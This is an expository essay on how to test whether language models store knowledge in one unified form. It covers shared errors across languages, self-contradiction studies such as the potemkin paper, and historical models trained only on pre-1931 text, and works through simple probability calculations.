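A model that gives the same correct birth year for a writer in English and in Dutch may have learned it separately from texts in each language. Separate learning is a less plausible explanation when the year is wrong, because both sets of texts would have had to lead to the same mistake. Ohmer and colleagues therefore treat a *shared error*, the same wrong answer to two versions of a question, as stronger evidence of one underlying representation than a shared correct answer. They make the argument in words, but a short calculation shows how large the difference can be.

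Suppose one model has a single store of knowledge for both languages and another has two independent stores. Each store gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.025.

- *A shared correct answer* has probability 0.9 with one store and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with two. It favours one store by 0.9/0.81, or about 1.1 to 1.
- *A shared error* has probability 0.1 with one store and 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025 with two. It favours one store by 0.1/0.0025, or 40 to 1.

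For accuracy *a* and *k* equally likely wrong answers, the ratio is 1/*a* for a shared correct answer and *k*/(1 − *a*) for a shared error. At these values, 35 shared correct answers would provide as much evidence as one shared error. A shared error is most informative when the model makes few errors and many wrong answers are possible.

The calculation assumes that answers from a single store never contradict each other, that the model is equally accurate in both languages, and that all the questions are equally hard. Its most important assumption is that errors in the two stores are independent. The next table keeps accuracy at 0.9 and varies only the pattern of errors in two separate stores.

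| How two separate stores err | Probability of a shared error | Evidence for one store |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with four equally likely wrong answers | 0.0025 | 40 to 1 |
| Independently, but always with the same tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 10 to 1 |
| On the same questions, with four equally likely wrong answers | 0.025 | 4 to 1 |
| On the same questions, with the same tempting wrong answer | 0.1 | 1 to 1 |

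In the last row, a shared error is no evidence. Real questions often have a tempting wrong answer, such as the silver medallist when the question is about bronze. Outdated answers, such as the name of a former mayor, come close to the last row because old texts in every language give the same name.

GPT-3.5's errors in English and German overlap more than they would if it had an independent store of knowledge for each language, but less than they would if it had a single shared store. In the 2023 paper, after translation from English into German, the model kept 89% of its correct PAWS answers but only 67% of its incorrect ones. When the English prompt stayed the same, it kept 99% and 98%. Ohmer and colleagues infer that it had learned some of the correct answers separately in each language. But GPT-3.5 got only 24% of the German questions wrong overall, so with independent stores it would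 have repeated about 24% of its English errors in German. It repeated almost three times as many. A partly shared store would explain this, and so would sentence pairs difficult enough to mislead two separate stores. PAWS's creators swapped words around to make its sentence pairs misleading.

Models from different companies certainly do not share a store, so comparing their errors tests the independence assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard of test results. When two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. At the Helm rate, a match between two wrong answers favours a single store by only about 1.7 to 1 (1/0.6), instead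 of the 3 to 1 implied by the chance rate. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Similarly, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. These models probably learned from much of the same English text. One model's English and German sources overlap less, so its errors in the two languages may be closer to independent, but we can't assume that they are.

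### What later studies found across languages

Another way around the problem is to test facts that a model is unlikely to have learned in more than one language. The ECLeKTic test set takes its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. A model that answers one of them correctly in another language has probably carried the fact across, so on this test correct answers in both languages are good evidence that the model draws on a common store of facts. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, ran the test on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much newer than GPT-3.5. GPT-5 answered correctly in both the original language and the other one in 50.9% of cases, and Gemini did so in 51.3%.

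Piratla and colleagues conclude that a model usually has the same knowledge in both languages but is less confident in one. They do not think the failures come mainly from separate stores of knowledge for each language. One question, from a Hindi article, asked when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. If the model could retrieve the fact only in Hindi, its answers in other languages should have been wild guesses, but they were scattered around the right year, 1992. The researchers collected ten answers to each question in each language and compared the averages. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages in two languages were about as close as two correct answers would be. On a second test, which mixed languages within multiple-choice questions, they put the figure at 95%.

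Their results also add to the doubt about testing at a low temperature. With the temperature at zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 to the Kreeda Bharti question every time, but at the normal setting its answers averaged 1991.7. One run at a low temperature can therefore make an uncertain model look certain of an answer that differs from its average.

But noise cannot be the whole explanation. If wrong answers were only scattered around the right one, repeating a question in the same language and taking the most common answer should help. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general facts in 13 languages. When the model reasoned in the language of the question, it was right 62.1% of the time with one attempt and 61.2% with a majority vote over 13 attempts. A majority vote over attempts in 13 different languages was right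 72.3% of the time. For example, when the model was asked in Italian where an Argentine lawyer had studied, it named the University of Buenos Aires when it reasoned in English, but gave the correct answer, La Plata, when it reasoned in Spanish.

Consistency rose as well, from 49.8% agreement across languages when the model was asked directly to 74.1% with the vote over 13 languages. Because more accurate answers agree more often anyway, Diskind and colleagues sorted the pairs of answers into three groups: both correct, one correct and both incorrect. Using the original rate of agreement within each group, they calculated that the improved accuracy alone would raise agreement to 68.1%. The remaining six points were a gain in consistency itself.

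The small advantage GPT-3.5 had when asked about Dutch writers in Dutch also appears in later models. Hupkes and Nikolay Bogoychev's *MultiLoKo* (2025) is a benchmark of questions of local interest in 31 languages. Models generally did better on them in the local language than in English, by an average of 3.2 points for GPT-4o, 6.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.6 for Llama 3.1 405B. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. The larger models were more accurate, but several still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports unstable answers across languages in four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, based on 20 answers to each question.

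Accuracy and consistency do not always improve together. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola paraphrased questions in each of six languages and measured how similar in meaning 11 open models' answers were. Similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.64 in English but only 0.39 over all six languages. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was more accurate than the 80-billion-parameter version (41.3% compared with 35.1%), but its similarity score was lower (46.1 compared with 49.1).

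von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, got a comparable result by training models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but it did not give the highest consistency. A method that rewarded agreement between languages did most for consistency, but the gain did not carry over when the models had to write their answers freely.

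## GPT-4o's repeated mistakes and concepts defined but not applied

A paraphrase or translation keeps the same request, so a model could pass both tests by storing one answer for each kind of question, with no connection between those answers. To rule that out, an examiner has to test the same information with different tasks.

### Mistakes that repeat only within a task

Wolfram and Schein tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced, this way in a 2025 paper for a workshop on assessing world models. They looked for repeated mistakes, which are stronger evidence of a single store than repeated correct answers. If GPT-4o had one picture of the world, any flaw in it should show up wherever the model used that picture. GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when a prompt was rephrased or translated, but often didn't when the prompt was substantially different, so Wolfram and Schein doubt that its responses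 reflect one universal world model.

For example, suppose a model puts Rome at 39 degrees north, when the true figure is almost 42, and repeats the mistake in French and Finnish. Someone then asks it whether Rome or New York is farther north. New York is at 40.7 degrees, so a model working from its own figure for Rome should wrongly answer New York. If it answers Rome, an accuracy score would count the answer as correct, even though it contradicts the model's own figure.

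Some invented probabilities show why a change of task is needed.

| How the model stores information | Repeats an error after a paraphrase | Repeats it in a different task |
|---|---|---|
| One store for all tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One store for each kind of task | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A separate habit for each wording | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An error that persists when the question is rephrased favours a single store over separate habits by 9 to 1. It doesn't distinguish a single store from one store per task, because both predict it equally well. If the error also persists when the task changes, that favours a single store over one per task by 8 to 1. If it disappears, that favours one store per task by 4.5 to 1. Agreement across rephrasings therefore cannot establish a unified internal model, however many rephrasings the examiner tries.

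This is a problem for Kunievsky and Evans's definition. They vary the wording of a prompt by translating it through several unrelated languages and back into English, which leaves the task unchanged. A model with a separate store for each task could therefore meet the definition, which requires only that the model give stable answers across rewordings and respond to changes of intent.

GPT-4o's results fit the philosopher Ben Levinstein's more modest view in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*. He thinks language models do build world models, but only "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work".

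### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when asked to write in one. When shown the result, it recognised that the words did not rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such a failure a *potemkin*, after the sham villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

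The argument starts from exams for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Formally, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f*\* on every question in the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. An exam that works for people is therefore sure to work for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt this, because one skill often predicts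 similar skills in people but does not in current AI.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had three tasks:

- *Classify:* decide whether a given example is a true instance of the concept.
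- *Generate:* write an example that also meets some extra conditions.
- *Edit:* change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

In a separate test, each model wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept. The researchers then showed the model each example in a new conversation and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. A model that always answered yes would be wrong about half of the time.

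The published scores for classification and for this last test are twice the actual error rates, so that guessing scores 1. The next table halves them so that every column is a percentage.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Contradicts its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
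| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

Mancoridis and colleagues asked whether the models had slightly wrong but stable concepts, or conflicting ones. Judging by the last column, the answer seems to depend on the model. GPT-4o contradicted itself on almost a third of its own examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 52% of its game theory examples, no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, almost never contradicted itself, although it made about as many mistakes as the others when applying concepts. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, contradicted themselves 8% and 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 would rank far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on self-agreement alone, but Claude did better at both generating and editing.

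Another procedure needs no human graders. After a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it writes and answers five related questions, then grades its answers in separate conversations. It also grades versions of the answers to which it has deliberately added a subtle error. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time.

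Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But it is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade comes from a misunderstood concept. Some may come from arithmetic mistakes, or from missing an error that the model had deliberately made hard to spot. Such mistakes might explain why o3-mini, which was so consistent about its own examples, got an unexpected grade 33% of the time here.

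### Answering questions about one's own explanation

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, separated the two tasks in another way. A model explains a concept, such as graph theory, and uses the explanation to write multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Later it answers the questions without seeing the explanation. The researchers tested five models on 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects, and had the model paraphrase every question three times. They define accuracy as the share of answers that match the key, but the model wrote the key, so a match shows only that its answer is consistent with its own key.

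GPT-4o's answers mostly agreed when a question was paraphrased. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro scored each question as 1 − (*u* − 1)/4, where *u* is the number of different answers among its four versions. The average was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An average of 0.95 means that GPT-4o's answers differed on at most one question in five. Yet both models did noticeably worse against their own answer keys than on MMLU-Pro, the published benchmark from which the subjects were taken. The researchers conclude that the models could explain more than they understood.

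The comparison with MMLU-Pro is unfair because the new questions can have several correct options, while those in MMLU-Pro have one. The sample question on graph theory has ten options, five of them correct. If a model judges each option correctly 95% of the time and must get all ten right, it will answer only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such questions correctly. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro also emphasize that scores fell most in subjects where the models had scored high on MMLU-Pro. But the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.361, and when two measures are so weakly correlated, the highest scores on one usually go with less exceptional scores on the other.

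Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues had earlier tested the knowledge around a question in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022). They asked whether a model that correctly answers that mountains are tall can be relied on to answer other questions about mountains. The common-sense questions came from one dataset and the related facts from ConceptNet, a database of links between concepts. They turned each fact into a yes-or-no question ("Are book used for school?") and paired it with a false counterpart, because some small models answered yes to nearly everything. *Conceptual consistency* measures how well a model's score on the related facts predicts whether it gets the common-sense question right.

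Ten models, the largest with 66 billion parameters, showed moderate consistency. It generally rose with size, though not between the two largest models. Part of the rise may have come from accuracy, because Sahu and colleagues measured prediction by average precision. For a useless predictor, average precision is about equal to the share of main questions that the model answers correctly, so a more accurate model would score higher even if the predictor were useless. The measure also doesn't count wrong answers that fit together, so it cannot detect a coherent but mistaken picture.

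### Whether the failure lies in the concept or the task

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects to Mancoridis and colleagues on the grounds that people, too, can often define concepts they cannot apply. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, so on this view a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The post's writer would have liked a human baseline, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

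Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They repeated their analysis with longer keystones, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify some examples correctly. It then counted as understanding the concept if it classified ten further examples correctly. The longer keystones improved its chances of doing so only modestly. They responded to the worry that the tasks were too hard for anyone by giving examples of failures that they said people who understand the concept would not make. But hand-picked examples don't show how often people would fail, so the claim that no human would answer like this remains unproven.

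The objection is weaker against the argument about unified models. A student who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but cannot recognise one has memorised a sentence and understood little of it, so we would not credit the student with a single understanding that serves both tasks. The same pattern in a language model supports the same conclusion, whether or not people show it too.

A more serious problem is that a model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the concept. The extra conditions for generating examples were demanding. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no number used twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of its game theory generation tasks but misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples. DeepSeek-R1 failed 63%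 and misclassified 9%. Both models could evidently recognise most of these concepts, and much of their trouble must have been with building examples that met the conditions.

The pattern was reversed on the psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1 failed only 18% of the generation tasks but misclassified 41% of the examples. These were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists set the correct labels by majority vote. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

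*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) examines simple relations, such as which of two events came first, and finds three main causes of conflicting answers. Sometimes a model gave an event different dates on different occasions. Sometimes it favored one answer, such as "before". Sometimes, when asked to compare A with B, it compared B with A and did not reverse the result. Only the first cause suggests that the model lacks a single stored fact. In the other two, the fact may be the same each time and the mistake comes later.

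Suppose that a model with a single store does the second task poorly and carries its error across only half of the time. An error that disappears then favours separate stores by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, instead of the earlier 4.5 to 1. An examiner should therefore first check that the model can do the second task when the prompt contains the necessary facts. If it can, a contradiction is stronger evidence about what it has stored.

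### Newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the test of whether a model accepts its own examples to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also added other pairs of tasks. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then tries to solve the new question. A score of 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and negative scores mean agreement worse than chance.

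| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept its own valid example | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Reject its own invalid example | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Accept its own list of examples | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Choose "none of the above" in its own question | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

On this scale, GPT-4o's 2025 result would be 0.36, while GPT-5.2 averages about 0.78 across the first two rows. The comparison is rough because the concepts are different, but it suggests that newer models contradict their own examples much less often. The last row is far worse, and with a standard error of 0.16, GPT-5.2's score could be due to chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked for malformed outputs and found few, so the models were at least following the instructions. But a low score in that row need not mean that a model's concept has changed, because a model may understand the subject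 of a question well and still leave a correct option in when it rewrites the question.

Mancoridis and Hitzig's other main finding is that the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more medical mistakes. They took a set of realistic cases in which doctors had confirmed that language models made mistakes, and counted how often each of the ten models repeated them. The correlation held after they allowed for differences in benchmark scores. It comes from a small number of models and does not show that consistency causes the mistakes, but it is what one would expect if some models apply the same misconception when they give advice and when they check it.

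## Language models trained only on old text

Historical models come close to the imaginary model in the argument about outdated answers, which is trained only on old data. Their developers mostly built them for other reasons. A historian may want to know how the Munich Agreement of 1938 looked to people at the time, but an ordinary model is also trained on text about the war that followed. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, so they train models only on text from before a fixed date.

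### Talkie, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

The largest historical model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

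All this text had to be transcribed from paper, and machine transcription introduces many errors. In controlled experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Ordinary sample conversations would have brought in modern facts, so Levine and colleagues taught the model to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They also had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's replies. They admit that this left traces, such as an earlier version writing in listicles after this training.

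Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) followed in June with TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. For its conversation training, they accepted an answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a source passage of the period. Ranke-4B, by Göttlich and colleagues, is a family of smaller models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

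### Measuring surprise at later events

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. If the model gives a token probability *p*, its surprise at that token is −log₂ *p* bits. Adding up the surprise and dividing by the length of the text gives

bits per byte = Σ(−log₂ *p*) / (number of bytes),

where a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark in plain English text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a 14-character phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. The surprises are 1, 2 and 4 bits, which makes 7/14 = 0.5 bits per byte. If the last token were an unfamiliar name with a probability of 1/1,024, the total would be 13 bits and the score 0.93. Counting bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently.

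Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The historical models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed flat and then fell slightly for recent decades.

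The cutoffs are real, but a model's surprise doesn't locate them exactly. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then measured its surprise at later histories that narrate events year by year. To allow for some passages being harder to predict, Liu divided by the surprise of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Four other modern models showed almost no difference. But the rise began in the 1820s, because the court chronicles that dominated the training text for that period ended in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, the corresponding figure fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The measure reflects how much the training text covers each year, and it missed some later material that Liu had already found in the training books.

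The low probability a language model assigns to an event also doesn't show whether it has a unified model or a separate habit for each wording. A language model with separate habits would assign the moon landing just as low a probability, provided that none of those habits came from text about the landing.

### What the models recall, and what leaked

Luo and colleagues also described each event to the models and asked what it was and what year it happened. They kept only the 1,744 events that a modern model could identify, and used that model to grade the answers. The strict score requires the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The lenient score requires only the added information. All figures are percentages.

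| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before conversation training | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, after it | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, before conversation training | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, after it | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Conversation training raised talkie's strict score from 2.9% to 34.5%. The training can hardly have taught the model that many events, so talkie had probably learned most of them already but could not produce them when asked. A historical model may therefore look inconsistent only because it is bad at answering questions.

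The right-hand columns measure leaks, or knowledge from after the cutoff. The scores are low partly because the models recall little of anything. If talkie recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, its lenient score of 0.9% would mean about 1.7% of the later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in few documents.

Leaks are hard to prevent because a library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old one. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multi-volume publications. The catalogue dated each series by its first year, so later volumes passed the date filter.

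Talkie's leaks are better known. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that it also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, when asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It added that a spark might still set off a conflagration.

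A model with a consistent picture of the twentieth century would not produce details of a war and also call that war unlikely. Talkie's knowledge seems to depend on the form of the question, with some prompts bringing out a few leaked facts that others do not. The evidence is thin because nobody seems to have asked both questions systematically. Talkie may also have treated the question about a future war as one asked before 1939, and answered as a writer of that time would have.

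### Marking an old model by present facts

Levine and colleagues tested how much the age of the text matters by training a twin of talkie on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin scored higher on average, though the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in scores.

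About half of talkie's shortfall therefore came from questions that its training text could not have prepared it for. Errors on these questions reflect when people wrote the text, not how well talkie learned from it. This supports the premise that errors due to old data are not signs of poor understanding. But not every error can be excused this way. Levine and colleagues suspect that the other half of the shortfall came from bad transcriptions and a different range of subjects.

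A benchmark's answer key can also be older than the model it tests. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found models giving answers that matched current web results but not the outdated answers in published benchmarks.

A historical model can score lower on a test because the wording is unfamiliar, even when the questions contain no modern facts. Luo and colleagues took a modern test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description, kept the questions on timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite many of them in the style of the 1800s. The accuracy of TypewriterLM, the historical model, rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

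*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) made the opposite comparison by scoring models against answers from the past. Its benchmark has 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as an American encyclopaedia of 1897, and the genuine text supplies the correct answer. In one version of the test, a model scores a point if it gives the genuine answer a higher probability than several false or anachronistic ones. Talkie scored higher than its modern twin on this version.

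| Type of question | Talkie (%) | Modern twin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Writing a passage to fit a setting | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

The first two rows partly reflect style, because a model trained on the web assigns higher probability to modern prose regardless of its content. The third row is a fairer comparison of knowledge. So whether talkie or its twin is more accurate depends on the date of the answer key.

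Much larger modern models did far better than talkie when the models had to write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 96.1% on the knowledge and inference questions, and the conversational version of talkie got 22.6%. On longer passages, they scored 71.4 and 32.9 respectively, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. Talkie's prose sounded about 13 years too recent on average, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra. Underwood and colleagues point out that training a model only on old text does not guarantee that it will grasp the differences within that text. They also gave reasoning models a choice between one of their own poor answers and a genuine one. The models rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise faults in what they had written.

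### Why agreement on an outdated answer proves little

Suppose an examiner asks talkie which country governs Hong Kong, using two different wordings, and it answers "Britain" both times. That answer has been wrong since 1997. Is the consistency evidence that both answers come from one stored fact?

Almost every text from 1842 to 1930 that mentions Hong Kong's sovereignty says that it is British, so a model with separate habits for the two wordings would have learned "Britain" for both. If each habit gives that answer with probability 0.95, both do so 0.95² = 90% of the time, compared with 95% if the model stores the fact once and uses it for both wordings. Agreement on "Britain" therefore favours the single store by only 1.05 to 1, and agreement across five wordings favours it by only 1.2 to 1. An outdated answer is correct according to the training text, so it counts here as a shared correct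 answer rather than a shared error.

Suppose talkie answers "Denmark" both times, an answer the old texts give no reason for. If the remaining 5% of the probability is spread evenly over ten wrong countries, the calculation used for GPT-3.5's shared errors favours a single store over two independent habits by 200 to 1 (10/0.05). "Portugal" would be weaker evidence for a single store, because the Portuguese governed nearby Macau and two independent habits could easily lead to the same error.

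Kunievsky and Evans's example is of the weaker kind. Economic reports from 2020 would mostly agree on the figures for that year, so a model with no unified picture could repeat them in any wording. To apply the distinction, an examiner has to know whether a wrong answer was ever right. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the correct answers for 1,342 facts with the dates between which each held, so an examiner can check this for those facts. If a wrong answer was never right, the examiner should also search the training text for it, in case an old misprint produced the same mistake in several habits.

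Some facts change even within an old corpus. For Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked for the current president of the United States, it might name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, or reply that the president was Mr. Buchanan and that Mr. Lincoln was expected to succeed him. The second reply is 70 years out of date even for talkie, but it is coherent, since both parts fit 1860 or early 1861. Talkie may represent several periods coherently without consistently treating one of them as the present. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud says that it cannot yet work out its own cutoff.

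### A test with linked questions

A better test would use linked questions that the old texts never answer outright. At the end of 1930 the record for running a mile was 4 minutes 10.4 seconds, set by Paavo Nurmi in 1923. The previous record was 4 minutes 12.6 seconds. An examiner could run the following test:

1. Ask for the record in several wordings, and note the time that the model gives.
2. Tell the model that a man has just run a mile in 4 minutes 11 seconds, and ask whether this is a new record. Repeat the question with other times, and find the point at which the answer changes from yes to no.
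3. Compare that point with the record that the model gave.
4. Repeat step 2 with the record stated in the prompt, to check that the model can compare two times at all.

A model that uses Nurmi's time as the mile record should answer that 4:09 would break the record and 4:11 would not. If it answers that both would, it may be using the older record here, even if it gave Nurmi's time when asked directly. A 4:09 mile is far too slow to be a record today, so grading against present facts would mark the consistent answer wrong. The consistency test compares the model's answers only with each other, and old newspapers don't contain those answers for the model to memorise.

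Historical models suit this test because their training text is limited and searchable. Luo and colleagues have released the training text of TypewriterLM, so anyone can check whether it answers a linked question. Combining the test with odd errors would make it stronger. If a model gives a record that appears nowhere in its training text, and its yes-or-no answers change at that same time, it is very unlikely to be answering each question from a separate habit.

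Nobody appears to have published a test of consistency across rephrasings on a model trained only on old text. The surprise tests include no questions, and the recall tests include only one about each event. Chronologic's inference questions require reasoning, but they supply the necessary information, so they don't show whether a model reasons from facts it has stored. The novelist Robin Sloan asked talkie the more ambitious question of whether electric circuits might correspond in some way to George Boole's logic, a connection Claude Shannon worked out in 1937. Talkie replied "I think not". This answer is little evidence of whether talkie is consistent, because most well-informed people in 1930 would have said the same, even with a coherent view of both subjects.

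The low recall scores suggest that today's historical models would fail many linked questions because they are weak overall. Levine and colleagues plan much larger models, whose failures would be easier to interpret.

### Ordinary models with mixed dates

A historical corpus at least has a deliberately chosen end date. The training data for ordinary models contain many versions of the same information, and the latest version is not necessarily the most common. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well several open models predicted each version.

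Pythia's training data included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the model best matched the version from that month. RedPajamas had a 2023 copy in its training data but best matched versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its data came from versions older than 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that this happens because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and because the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. This helps explain why the models tested by van Adrichem and colleagues mostly gave answers that were already out of date at the models' cutoffs.

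*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on medical questions from systematic reviews, including 512 whose answers had changed over time, and found that every model had memorised some outdated answers.

Such a model has often learned the newer fact too. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new chief executive or head of government. The models gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of cases. The paper then excluded cases where the model seemed not to know the newer name. In 4% to 10% of the rest, the older name was more probable when the question had no date, but the newer name was more probable when the question included a suitable one. Putting a simple date at the start of the prompt produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicting cases.

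These percentages need care because Hossain and colleagues included only conflicts in which a dated question had brought out the newer name. The 19% to 39% of conflicts in which the simple date at the start failed may be more informative. Some conflicts may also arise because "Who is the president?" does not specify a year, so a model that assumes an earlier one can give an older name without contradicting itself. A consistency test should therefore put the same date in every version of the question.

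One advantage of training text with mixed dates is that agreement across rephrasings can be stronger evidence for a single store. Suppose separate habits would each produce the old answer with probability 0.55 and the new one otherwise. Five habits would all produce the old answer only 5% of the time, so five matching outdated answers would favour a single store by 11 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 when the whole corpus contains the same answer. But this again assumes that the habits are independent. If older answers are more common in the data for every wording, most of the advantage disappears.

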